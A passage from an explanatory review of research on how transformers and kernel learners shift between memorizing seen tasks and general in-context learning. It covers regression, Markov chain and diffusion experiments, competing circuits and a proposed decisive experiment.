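| 9 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| 99 | 1.50 | 1.01 |

After one example the two estimates are almost the same, although the blurred predictor does no averaging with ridge regression. They diverge only as the context grows. But on a seen task with slope 2, both are within 0.03 of the correct slope after nine noiseless examples, so a fit to seen tasks with contexts of this length would hardly distinguish them.

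Even a perfect match with the average would not show that a network contains two computations. In the urn setting, both predictors depend only on how many balls of each kind have appeared. A network could count the balls and use a single MLP to turn the counts directly into the averaged forecast. It would fit the formula exactly without computing the retrieval forecast and the general forecast separately. Wurgaft and colleagues say their account does not explain how a network weights the two solutions internally.

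Varying the number of attention heads, the parts of an attention block that work in parallel, doesn't settle this either. Park and colleagues expected more heads to let a network support more predictors at once, but networks with one head behaved much like those with sixteen. The team suspects that several algorithms can share a single head. In classification, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strategy left after long training combines stored labels with use of the context and shares some circuits with the strategy it replaces.

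## The view that general learning is unfinished memorization

On the averaging view, a network has two predictors, and training shifts the weight from one to the other. Turnbull and Simon argue that one predictor can explain the same behaviour. In their account, training always pushes the network toward the retrieval predictor, because that predictor has the lowest possible error on the training data. The network learns that predictor's simple parts first, and these parts alone come close to the general predictor. They therefore describe a network that does well on held-out tasks as "underfitting the memorizing solution".

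The two predictors differ only in the prior, which is the list of seen tasks for retrieval and a normal distribution for ridge regression. Turnbull and Simon show that replacing the list with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance turns the retrieval predictor into ridge regression, with the pool's mean and covariance instead of the source's. The general predictor is therefore roughly a retrieval predictor that uses only the average and spread of the tasks in the pool. This is true for any learner, but it doesn't explain why a learner would pick up the average and spread first.

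### Kernel regression and spectral bias

Turnbull and Simon answer that question for kernel regression. A kernel is a fixed formula for how similar two inputs are, for example one whose value decreases as the distance between them grows. To predict the target for a new input, kernel regression multiplies the input's similarity to each training input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Training sets only the coefficients. Here, an input is a whole sequence, written as one list of numbers. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, plus the query (the last *x*, whose *y* is missing), the list has 152 entries.

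Very wide neural networks can behave in the same way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move during training and the network is equivalent to kernel regression. In the "rich" regime, the network's internal features change to suit the data. This is called feature learning, and kernel regression doesn't do it.

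Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated how quickly kernel regression learns each part of its target. The kernel and the data determine a set of basic functions, and the target is a weighted sum of them, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Each basic function has a number η, its eigenvalue. After *P* training samples, the learner has on average acquired this fraction of the component:

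*P*η / (*P*η + κ)

Here κ is the same for all components. If *P*η is 100 times κ for one component, the learner has learned 99 percent of it, but only 1 percent of a component whose eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller. This tendency to learn components with large eigenvalues first is called spectral bias.

For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon study, the basic functions are approximately polynomials in the entries of the sequence. Their eigenvalues fall steeply with degree, the number of entries multiplied together in a term, so the learner picks up the low-degree parts of the retrieval predictor first. In the regression experiments every training sequence is new, so longer training means more samples, and the same order should appear during training.

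### Three phases in regression

A task vector has *d* entries, the context has *L* examples, and *m* is the average of the seen tasks. Each input entry has variance 1/*d*. The retrieval predictor has no components of even degree, so learning starts with degree one, then moves to degree three, then to five and above.

In the first phase, the learner knows only the degree-one component, which multiplies the query by *m*. It predicts from the average training task and ignores the examples. In the second phase it adds the main degree-three component. Its estimate of the hidden vector is then approximately

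*ŵ* = *m* + (*d* / (*L* + *d* + 1)) × (Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − (*L*/*d*) *m*)

and its prediction is *ŵ* times the query. The sum Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ measures how the outputs in the context correlate with each entry of the inputs. Its product with the query has degree three because each term multiplies an output, an input entry and a query entry.

The average value of each *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is *w*/*d*, where *w* is the true task vector. The estimate therefore averages

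*m* + (*L* / (*L* + *d* + 1)) × (*w* − *m*)

The learner's estimate moves most of the way from the average task to the true task *w*, whether or not *w* is in the training pool. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, it moves 16/25, or 0.64, of the way. If the average task is zero, the estimate averages 0.64 for an entry whose true value is 1.

The factor is the ratio of signal variance to total variance. Suppose the average task is zero, the tasks have variance 1 in every direction, and the targets contain no noise. Each entry of Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ then has variance *L*²/*d*² from differences between tasks and a further *L*(*d* + 1)/*d*² from the randomness of the inputs. The best multiplier shrinks the sum by the ratio of the first variance to the total, which is *L*/(*L* + *d* + 1).

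Linear attention reaches almost the same estimate, while a kernel learner continues toward retrieval. Turnbull and Simon estimate that kernel regression needs about *L*²*d*²/2 sequences to learn the degree-three component, or about 8,000 in the example. Most of these sequences are wasted, because the learner first has to fit about as many degree-two components that contribute nothing to the target.

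Even a learner that stops at the best moment usually does worse than ridge regression, because the factor approaches 1 slowly as the context grows. Another component, of degree five, also helps on held-out tasks and would add another 0.21 in the example, but other degree-five components favour the seen tasks if the pool is skewed. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks with feature learning often learn the helpful component earlier than the kernel theory predicts if the pool has little skew.

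In the third phase, the higher-degree components pull the estimate toward the nearest seen task. For example, the retrieval estimate for the earlier pool with slopes −1 and 1 is the S-shaped curve tanh(*S*/σ²), where *S* is the sum of the products *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ. The simplest approximation to this curve is a straight line in *S*, and the next one adds a term in *S*³. The table gives the average estimates with 25 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, with each approximation fitted as closely as possible to the training data.

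| Approximation to the retrieval predictor | Seen task, slope 1 | Held-out task, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in *S* | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Line plus a term in *S*³ | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Full retrieval predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each step improves the estimate for the seen task and worsens the estimate for the held-out task. In the middle row, the held-out estimate equals a weighted average of the full retrieval predictor (30 percent) and the straight line (70 percent). A learner that acquires a single function piece by piece can therefore look as if it were averaging two predictors.

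### Experiments with fixed features

Turnbull and Simon first compared their theory with kernel regression on 16 tasks of five numbers each. The predicted errors matched the measured ones up to about 50,000 training sequences. Kernel regression requires too much computation well before the third phase, so they switched to random features networks, whose features are also fixed.

One such network trained on eight tasks of four numbers, with five examples per sequence, and went through all three phases. Between about 100,000 and a million sequences, it learned the degree-three component, and its error on held-out tasks fell below the retrieval predictor's. The error was lowest once the network had fully learned this component. After about 10 million sequences, the network began to learn the next component and the error rose again. Measurements of how much of each component the network had learned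 also support this order.

The same theory explains how the network solved held-out tasks after training on only four. In three dimensions, four vectors that average zero and have the same variance in every direction must be the corners of a regular tetrahedron, such as (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Their mean and covariance exactly match those of the source, so the degree-three component is right for any task. The contexts held 96 examples, which gives a factor of 0.96. The network began to generalize after about a million sequences and had not started to memorize when training ended after nearly a billion. Turnbull and Simon expect that it would eventually memorize the four tasks. They ran this experiment only once.

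These experiments show that in-context regression does not require feature learning, but the fixed features were not arbitrary. To reduce the data needed, the researchers designed a kernel whose predictions are always proportional to the query and which omits many components that don't contribute to the target. The random features networks approximate this kernel. Turnbull and Simon call it an "informed guess" that ordinary kernels would behave the same way with enough data. The components they calculated closely matched those of four ordinary kernels, and a standard Gaussian kernel's errors matched their predictions as far as they could test.

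### Transformers and the shape of the task pool

According to the theory, each stage of memorization depends on a particular statistic of the task pool. The component of degree three uses the covariance. The skewness, which measures how lopsided the pool is, first appears in full at degree five, and the kurtosis at degree seven. Kurtosis uses fourth powers to describe a distribution's shape beyond its spread. The average fourth power is 3 for a normal distribution with variance 1, but 1 for the slopes −1 and 1. A normal distribution has no skewness and no excess kurtosis, so a learner can use these statistics to detect how the pool differs from one.

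This leads to a prediction that Turnbull and Simon tested on transformers, which do learn features. They trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks, each task a vector of eight numbers, with 16 examples per sequence. They used three kinds of pool, all with a mean of exactly zero and the same variance in every direction. The first kind was otherwise random. The other two consisted of 128 vectors and their negatives, which removes all skewness. The researchers then adjusted these vectors until the excess kurtosis was 30 percent of its original size in one kind and almost zero in the other.

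| Task pool | Behaviour on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | Approaches ridge regression, then memorizes |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | Approaches ridge regression, memorizes later |
| Symmetric, almost no kurtosis | Approaches ridge regression and stays general throughout training |

This is the strongest evidence for the theory. All three pools contain 256 distinct tasks, so a network that could identify them would lower its training error in every case. The retrieval predictor's error on held-out tasks also differed only slightly between the pools. If the timing depended mainly on the length of the task list and the gain from storing it, as in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, all three networks should have started memorizing at about the same time.

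However, the random pool differs from the other two in skewness as well as kurtosis, so comparing the two symmetric pools is cleaner, although the adjustment also reduced sixth-order statistics in both. The runs were fairly short, at 19 million sequences compared with 128 million in a standard run by Raventós and colleagues. The pool without kurtosis still has higher-order statistics that a network could use to memorize, and Turnbull and Simon expect this memorization to happen much later. Researchers disagree about whether general learning can last indefinitely.

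*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from transformers that had already memorized their regression tasks. It uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects a network's output. The directions in weight space with the most influence tend to matter for many inputs, while directions that serve only a few inputs have little influence on average.

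For each part of a three-block transformer, researchers kept only the component of the weights that lay in the most influential directions. Doing this to the second block's MLP made the network worse on seen tasks but better on held-out ones, recovering about half of the held-out performance it had lost since its best point in training. Doing the same to the attention layer only made performance worse. The general solution had therefore not entirely disappeared, which fits the idea that memorization adds finer detail to it. But the result would also fit a network with separate circuits for retrieval and general learning.

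### Why the number of tasks matters

In this account, the number of seen tasks, *T*, matters because it changes the statistics of the pool. A larger random sample from a normal distribution looks more like that distribution. Its covariance becomes more even, which improves the degree-three estimate, and its skewness and excess kurtosis shrink, which weakens the components that favour seen tasks. Each entry of these statistics typically deviates from its value in the source distribution in proportion to 1/√*T*, so the deviations in a pool of 4,096 tasks are about a quarter of those in a pool of 256.

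Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the seen tasks are, not on how many there are. The transformer experiment supports this, since all three pools had the same number of tasks. The experiment with four tasks supports a weaker claim. Those tasks are the corners of a tetrahedron, which resembles a normal distribution only in its mean and covariance. For example, the product of the three entries is 1 at every corner but would average 0 in a normal distribution. The network generalized because the mean and covariance were right and it had not yet learned to use the other statistics. In the theory, longer contexts also shrink the coefficients of the higher-degree components, and this network had 96 examples in each sequence.

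The conclusion also depends on the source being a normal distribution. If the source were not normal, as with the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, the pool's kurtosis would partly reflect the source, and a learner that used it would learn something that also applies to held-out tasks. The theory would then have to separate the higher-order statistics that the pool shares with its source from those that arise by chance in sampling.

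### The same order in diffusion models

Diffusion models pose the same puzzle. They learn to remove noise from training images, then generate images by starting from pure noise. The denoiser with the lowest training error averages the training images, weighted by how well each one fits the noisy input. This is the retrieval predictor with training images instead of tasks and noisy images instead of contexts. It can only reproduce the training set, yet trained models generate new images.

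Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. The models began to generate good images after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. They began to copy training images much later, after a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set. This was roughly 300 steps per photograph, or about 1.2 million steps for 4,096 photographs. The delay was the same when every step used the whole training set, so it does not come from seeing each photograph less often. Above a certain number of photographs, which depends on the model, the model lacks the capacity to memorize them at all.

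In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) traced the two times to two groups of eigenvalues. Components with large eigenvalues capture features of the whole set of images. Components with the smallest eigenvalues follow the noise added to individual images, and the model learns these last. Penalizing this second group suppressed memorization in realistic networks, so these components probably cause the copying.

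The second group exists only because the model is trained on each image with many different samples of noise. In-context regression is similar in that the network is trained on each task through many different contexts, but Turnbull and Simon derive their order from polynomial degree rather than from a separate group of this kind. The parallel is strong evidence that learners can generalize on the way to memorizing, but weaker evidence for the specific role of the mean and covariance, since convincing images of faces presumably require more than those two statistics.

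### Beyond kernels and linear regression

The theory covers one family of tasks, linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Turnbull and Simon believe that general solutions also lie within the low-degree part of retrieval in other settings, but have not shown this. They also have not proved that their method for finding the components works, and rely on numerical checks instead.

Feature learning is the other large gap. Simon and colleagues note that kernel theories often overestimate how much data a network needs because they leave out the network's ability to learn useful features. The theory may therefore predict the order of learning in a transformer better than its timing. Attention does not seem essential to the overall pattern, since Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that plain MLPs also move from the retrieval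 predictor to ridge regression as the task count rises.

There is good evidence that networks with feature learning also learn simple statistics first. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on artificial ones that shared only the mean and covariance of each class. The classifiers did well on the artificial pictures early in training and worse later, much like a regression network on held-out tasks. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that transformers trained on text stop improving on interactions among a few words while still learning interactions among many.

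However, these studies concern statistics of the inputs, while Turnbull and Simon's theory concerns statistics of the task pool, which the network never receives directly. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, also warns against equating spectral bias with the preference for simple statistics. It suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that these often happen to be simple.

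Markov chains are a harder case for the theory, because it isn't clear how an induction head could be an unfinished version of the task recognition head that Gibson and colleagues traced.

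## Whether the strategies blend or run side by side

An induction head and a task recognition head are different circuits, so a network with both could use one at a time or combine their forecasts. A network could also have a single circuit whose forecasts fall between the two strategies. Researchers call several of these arrangements a "mixture", although they lead to different predictions.

A "blend" of two strategies can mean that each forecast averages them. It can also mean that one network retrieves the solutions to some tasks and works out others from the context, or that each network settles on a single strategy, which varies between training runs. The table compares these cases for coins seen in training that land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, assuming both strategies have an equal share.

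| What is mixed | Seen coin, 8 heads in 10 flips | Held-out coin, 60 heads in 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts: one network averages both strategies | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Tasks: one network retrieves seen coins only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Runs: each network has one strategy | 0.80 or 0.75 | 0.80 or 0.60 |

Averaging the results of many runs makes the last row look like the first, so the mean curve for several networks can suggest blending that occurs in none of them. In the middle row, the network must also judge from the flips whether any stored coin fits.

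Determining whether a network contains one circuit or two requires evidence from inside the network, because even a perfect fit to the averaging model would not show that it contains two.

### Common and rare tasks in one network

Yan and colleagues trained a single network on data that favored using both strategies. The tasks were six-sided dice, regression vectors of six numbers, or Markov chains with six states. Three common tasks supplied 90 percent of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10 percent. With 1,024 rare tasks, each common task appeared about 3,000 times as often as each rare one, so the network could easily store the common tasks but had little chance to store any particular rare one.

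The analysis begins with the task vectors. At each position in a sequence, the network's internal state is a list of 128 numbers. The researchers averaged this list over many long sequences from one common task and subtracted the average over all three tasks. The result is that task's vector, *θ*ₖ. The three vectors add up to zero, so they form the corners of a triangle with zero at its centre. In networks trained on the common tasks alone, the internal state is approximately

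*h* ≈ *μ* + Σₖ *β*ₖ*θ*ₖ + *ν*

Here *μ* is the average state at that position, and *ν* encodes the current symbol. The weights *β*ₖ are never negative and add up to one. Equal weights put the state at the centre of the triangle, and a weight of one puts it at a corner. The weights track the posterior. For example, posterior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 put the state inside the triangle, towards the first corner.

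Yan and colleagues moved the state to random points in the triangle to check that later layers use this position. In the Markov networks, the average divergence between the network's forecast and the forecast that fits the new point fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they swapped two corners but stayed in the same plane, the divergence fell only to 0.14. The network's forecast therefore depends on where the state lies within the plane.

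This triangle has too little room for held-out tasks. After any given state, the forecast for a six-state chain has five free probabilities, but a point in a plane has only two coordinates. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Suppose a network's forecasts for held-out tasks are accurate and change smoothly with its internal state. For some of these tasks, the distance between the internal state and the plane must then be at least

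(*c* − *δ*)/*L* − *C*/(2^(*d*/*k*) − 1)

Here, *d* is the number of independent ways the forecast can vary, *k* is the number of dimensions the task vectors span, *δ* is the largest forecast error, *L* limits how fast the forecast can change with the state, and *c* and *C* are constants. If *d* is much larger than *k*, the last term almost vanishes, and an accurate network has to use directions outside the plane. With *d* = 5 and *k* = 2, that term may still be large, so the theorem makes a separation plausible in these networks but doesn't guarantee one. The theorem also doesn't require the new directions to be perpendicular to the plane.

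Further experiments with more complex chains provide a rough check of the theorem. The chains had eight states, and the next state depended on the last one, two or three states. The networks switched from retrieval to general learning at about 360, 70 and 10 rare tasks respectively. The theorem predicts a switch at fewer tasks when the dependence is longer, because longer dependence adds many free probabilities. But such chains also take more storage, which would have a similar effect.

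In the main experiments, the internal states for held-out tasks lay largely in the plane early in training and moved out of it only in networks with many rare tasks. Low overlap at the end of training would be weak evidence of separation, since two random planes in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But in the Markov networks, the directions that mattered most for held-out forecasts began with five to nine times as much overlap with the plane as random directions, and the overlap fell to chance as general learning developed. Yan and colleagues tentatively suggest that training separates the two because later layers use the plane as evidence about the common tasks, so anything else in it would disturb forecasts for those tasks.

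### Removing one strategy at a time

Yan and colleagues then ran two tests on networks with many rare tasks. In one, they suppressed the plane of task vectors in the network's internal state, and in the other, they suppressed a few directions perpendicular to that plane. They searched for the perpendicular directions that the rare tasks most depended on, without using any sequences from the common tasks.

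The table gives the damage as a percentage of the gain from context, which is how much reading the context normally reduces the loss. The figures are averages over several middle layers.

| Tasks | Plane suppressed: common tasks | Plane suppressed: held-out tasks | Other directions suppressed: common tasks | Other directions suppressed: held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
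| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | Almost 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing the same number of random directions raised the loss on held-out tasks by only about 2 to 3 percent. This is the best evidence that one network can handle some tasks by retrieval and others by general learning, and it is hard to reconcile with a fixed average of the two strategies. If retrieval had a substantial weight in every forecast, disrupting it should have changed the loss on held-out tasks much more than it did.

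Some of the figures exceed 100 percent because the researchers subtracted a component 1.5 to 2.5 times over, which reverses its direction rather than just removing it. A state near the corner for one common task then points away from that corner, and the network can do worse than it would without any context. Subtracting the component only once would probably do less damage. The search for the other directions also excluded the plane, which gave the common tasks some protection. But in the Markov networks, a search without this restriction still found directions that, in the last four of the six layers, overlapped the plane no more than random ones do.

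The strategies are separate in only part of the network. In the first five layers of the regression network, suppressing the perpendicular directions also raised the loss on common tasks, by 95 to 253 percent of the gain from context. In the last layer of the Markov network, suppressing them worsened performance more on common tasks than on held-out ones. Yan and colleagues think that the early layers compute statistics that both strategies need, and that the last layers convert the state into a forecast, whichever strategy produced it.

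Held-out tasks still lie partly in the plane. The transition frequencies of a held-out chain accounted for about half of the variation in the state's position in the plane, compared with 5 percent for random directions. The network seems to represent which common tasks a new one resembles, even though its forecast depends mostly on other directions. In the last two layers, those other directions mostly encode how often each state has followed the current one, the information 2-Gen uses.

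### Partly memorized task sets

How often a task appears seems to affect which strategy the network uses for it. In the Markov experiment, networks switched to general learning at about 150 rare chains. Each additional rare chain left less data for the others, so Yan and colleagues also ran a version in which every rare chain kept the share of the data it had in a pool of 64. These networks still relied more on retrieval with 256 rare chains. Increasing the network's width from 32 to 512 raised the switching point from about 32 rare chains to nearly 400, but never prevented the switch.

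Gibson and colleagues found that their networks memorized only part of a large pool of chains, even though all chains appeared equally often and the networks had no such reason to prefer some over others. They counted a seen chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 nats lower than that of 2-Gen, the best general predictor. This margin allows for small accidental advantages, since the difference in loss typically varied by about that much in three networks trained on an endless supply of new chains.

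With pools of up to about 256 chains, the networks eventually memorized nearly every chain. In larger pools, the share they memorized declined steadily as the pool grew, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at around 5,000 chains. Many chains were still unmemorized when training ended, so the researchers estimated the final shares by fitting curves to the progress of memorization.

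These networks could be retrieving the memorized chains and using general learning for the rest, but a count with a cutoff can't establish this. Even if a network gave retrieval the same small weight for every chain, only the chains that gain the most from retrieval might pass the cutoff. The full distribution of the differences would be more informative. Two separate groups of chains would point to selective storage, whereas one continuous spread would also be consistent with a small, uniform weight on retrieval.

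### Runs that settle on one strategy

Differences between training runs are easier to measure. For example, Kirsch and colleagues found that training losses formed two clusters near 6,000 tasks. Losses on new tasks split the same way for both digits and handwritten Japanese characters. The change was smoother for pictures of clothing, so a sharp split is common but depends on the data.

Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds on 94 Markov chains, the number at which an induction head became about as likely to form as not. Some networks developed one early in training. Others moved to 1-Mem instead and still had no induction head after 50,000 steps. Very few networks fell between these two outcomes.

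At this task count, the mean over seeds is a misleading measure of how much of a network's behaviour is general, because nearly every network has taken one route or the other. However, this split describes the route a network takes early in training, and the two groups may not stay separate. According to Gibson and colleagues, a network that forms an induction head with so few chains will later drift to retrieval, and during that drift its forecasts may well blend the two strategies.

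### Circuits that compete

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain the split between runs as a race between two circuits. In their experiment, a network classifies *K* random items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. A sequence shows 100 labelled items and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. Recall here is pure memorization, so the results do not apply directly to task retrieval.

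The network has one attention layer followed by an MLP. In a simplified model of it, attention copies labels, the MLP recalls them, and the network adds their outputs. Each output is the logarithm of the odds in favour of +1, so adding them multiplies the odds. If recall favours +1 by 3 to 1 and copying favours it by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. Averaging the two probabilities would give 0.825. Adding the outputs of circuits that work independently can therefore give a more confident prediction than either circuit gives alone, which averaging their probabilities cannot do.

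Although the circuits work independently, they learn from the same errors. In the early part of training, two numbers describe the copying circuit. The strength with which attention picks out the matching item is *β*, and the influence of the copied label on the output is *w*. They grow according to

d*w*/d*t* = (*c*/*N*)(e^*β* − *c*₂*w*) and d*β*/d*t* = (*c*/*N*)*w*e^*β*

*N* is the number of items in the context, *c*₂ is a number between 0 and 1, and *c* is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. *c* starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorizes more labels. Both equations contain *c*, so copying grows more slowly as recall improves. If *c* falls fast enough, the copying circuit never forms.

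Copying wins if, without competition, it would take less than twice the area under the curve of *c* over training. This area is larger when the MLP memorizes more slowly. In separate experiments with MLPs, Nguyen and Reddy found that the area grows roughly as *K*^0.7, while copying time grows in proportion to the context length *N*. The threshold in *K* should therefore grow as *N*^1.43. In their transformers the exponent was 1.41, so doubling the context length multiplied the threshold by about 2.7.

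This close match is good evidence that learning speed sets the threshold in this network. With a context of 100 items, the threshold was about 10,000 items. The MLPs could memorize up to 50,000 given enough time, so a lack of storage can't explain why they stopped memorizing at 10,000. Nguyen and Reddy note that storage could still be the limit in other cases.

The model also predicts the split between runs. The time needed for copying depends exponentially on the initial value of *β*, so small random differences at the start can determine the outcome. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items, close to the threshold. In all but a few, copying either appeared fairly early or had not appeared after about 450,000 steps.

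If the circuits are independent, then once copying is established, a small loss *L* on new items, which only copying can label, should go with a loss of about −½ ln(*L*) on seen items missing from the context. For *L* = 0.01, this gives 2.3. The networks that later lost the ability to copy followed the predicted curve closely. Still, Nguyen and Reddy chose the simplified model to reproduce the transformer's behaviour and did not derive it from the transformer's equations.

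Gibson and colleagues apply the same idea to Markov chains, where the competing strategy is task retrieval. They model the forecast as a weighted average of the outputs of two circuits, *a* and *b*:

*π* = *ϑπ*ₐ + (1 − *ϑ*)*π*_b

When circuit *a* gives a higher probability to the state that comes next than the other circuit does, training raises *ϑ*. A larger *ϑ* also directs more of the next weight update to circuit *a*. An early lead can therefore grow until one circuit dominates, even if the other would be better in the long run. In this model the strategies both blend and run side by side, since separate circuits contribute to one averaged forecast, but the blend is unstable.

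If the boundary at 94 chains results from such a race, changing the speed of either circuit should move it. The researchers slowed the induction head by cutting updates to first-layer attention on the previous state to a tenth of their normal size. This roughly doubled the number of chains at which the induction head first appeared. The architecture and data were unchanged, so a limit on storage alone would not explain the shift.

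The other intervention gave the second MLP the true identity of the chain, so the network no longer had to work it out from the context. This sped up memorization and raised the boundary about tenfold. It is a less clean test because it removes part of the problem as well as changing the speed of learning. The researchers confirmed that each intervention affected its intended circuit and had little effect on the other.

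### Circuits that share parts

Competing strategies can also share some components. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* shows this in two-layer transformers without MLPs, trained on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters with fixed labels. Each sequence contains two labelled characters followed by a third from the same class as one of them. The network can copy the label of the matching character. It can also recall the third character's label from training, but these networks did so only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. When it was absent, they did hardly better than chance.

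To see which strategy the network used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and Y has 25. The test shows X with 25 and Y with 24, and then X again. Copying gives the answer 25, while recall gives 24. The network mostly copied early in training and mostly recalled late. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and at one point the answers were evenly divided. This could mean either that the network gave both answers about equal weight on every sequence, or that it copied on some sequences and recalled on others.

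Both strategies use the second layer to find a label in the context and pass it to the output, but the first layer changes. While copying prevails, the first layer adds information about each character to the label that follows it, so the second layer can find the label next to the matching character. Later, each position in the first layer attends mainly to itself, so the second layer has to find the label through a stored association with the queried character.

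The researchers confirmed this by combining layers from different points in the same training run. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network hardly changed the behaviour, except in the initial phase before the second layer had formed. When they instead kept the first layer from a given point in training, the balance between the strategies stayed as it was at that point, although the second layer continued to develop.

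The shared layer makes the relationship between recall and copying partly cooperative. In this set-up, copying can't emerge quickly by itself and depends on the slower development of recall to get started. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, by contrast, recall only slows copying down. Different architectures may partly explain this. An MLP can store labels without help from attention, but a network without MLPs has to store them in the attention layers it also uses for copying.

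In Markov chain networks, 2-Mem and 2-Gen also share the first attention layer, which both use to bring in the previous state. Two strategies could therefore fall between fully separate circuits and a single circuit, sharing most of their machinery while a small part determines which one the network uses. Removing the shared part would damage both strategies and might lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that they were the same.

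### One circuit for both strategies

The strongest evidence against a clean division between the strategies is that a task recognition head can itself learn to generalize. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal network with only the parts such a head needs. The network can't form an induction head because it can't pick out earlier occurrences of the current state.

With few training chains, the minimal network did better than 2-Gen on seen chains and worse on new ones, as expected of a network that retrieves stored chains. With very many chains, its losses on both approached those of 2-Gen if the task vector had about 100 entries or more. Ten states form 100 ordered pairs, so a vector of that size can hold the frequency of every pair. The second MLP can then calculate the transition probabilities from these frequencies without looking up a stored chain.

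When trained on few chains, the network relied on retrieval even when its task vector was large enough to hold all the transition frequencies. The same architecture can therefore learn either strategy, and the training tasks help determine which.

The researchers also tested this in the full transformer by forcing the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly over the sequence, which rules out an induction head. When the internal state had about 100 entries, all four strategies appeared again as the researchers varied the number of chains and the training length. The internal state of their standard networks had only 64 entries, which may be one reason they relied on an induction head to generalize.

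A network of this kind has no separate retrieval circuit to remove. As its second MLP changes from recognizing stored chains to reading frequencies, the network could produce intermediate forecasts without averaging two outputs. These forecasts would look much like those of a network that blends two circuits. The experiments do not show how gradual this change is within a single run.

Turnbull and Simon's kernel learners are stronger evidence for the same point, because they have no circuits and still go from near-general solutions to retrieval as the training data increase. The transition between the strategies is therefore not evidence of separate circuits. Finding such evidence requires interventions inside the network, such as those Yan and colleagues carried out.

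### An experiment that could decide

Yan and colleagues' removal experiment comes closest to settling the question, but it involves three very common tasks. A more decisive version would use equally frequent tasks, and networks whose forecasts lie clearly between those of the retrieval and general predictors. Markov chains would be a good place to start, because researchers already know both circuits. A few hundred chains would be enough, with tests at several points while 2-Mem is replacing 2-Gen.

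To test how the strategies are arranged, the experimenter would disable one at a time in the trained network, because each possible arrangement would produce different results. Forcing the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly would disable an induction head, and forcing it to attend only to states that followed the current one would disable a recognition head.

| Arrangement | Induction head disabled | Recognition head disabled |
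|---|---|---|
| Two circuits with a fixed average | Forecasts move to retrieval on all chains | Forecasts move to general learning on all chains |
| Two circuits, chosen to suit the chain | Only held-out chains suffer | Only seen chains lose accuracy |
| One circuit for both strategies | One intervention changes little, or both damage all forecasts | One intervention changes little, or both damage all forecasts |

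The last row would be the hardest to interpret, because forcing attention into a new pattern could also give the later layers inputs they never received in training, and the resulting errors might look like the loss of a shared circuit. One safeguard is to replace the attention layer's output with its output on a different sequence from the same network, as Gibson and colleagues did when they swapped task vectors. The later layers would then at least receive a state they have learned to handle.

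The test would need long contexts from held-out chains at different distances from a seen chain. A network that averages the strategies with fixed weights should rely on retrieval equally at every distance, whereas a network that chooses its strategy should rely on retrieval less as the distance grows. The experimenter should also report each seed separately, because even with a perfect intervention, an average across networks would be misleading if half of them retrieved and half generalized.

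Regression would be a harder and probably more important test, because transformers trained on it match neither ridge regression nor the retrieval predictor over a wide range of task counts. The case for two mechanisms would be much stronger if disabling one set of directions left the network close to ridge regression and disabling another left it close to the retrieval predictor. If no such directions existed, a single function that training gradually refines would be the better explanation.

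## Whether the intermediate regime lasts

A network whose predictions fall between retrieval and general learning may still be changing. With more training, it could stay where it is, become fully general, or end up retrieving. Retrieval gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, which is a reason to expect networks to end up there, and those trained on few tasks do. For networks trained on many tasks, researchers disagree about whether general learning lasts or gives way to retrieval too slowly for anyone to have observed the change.

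### Generalization that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that a transformer can lose the ability to learn from context while its training loss is still falling. Researchers now use the term transient generalization for this pattern, in which good performance on held-out tasks appears during training and later fades.

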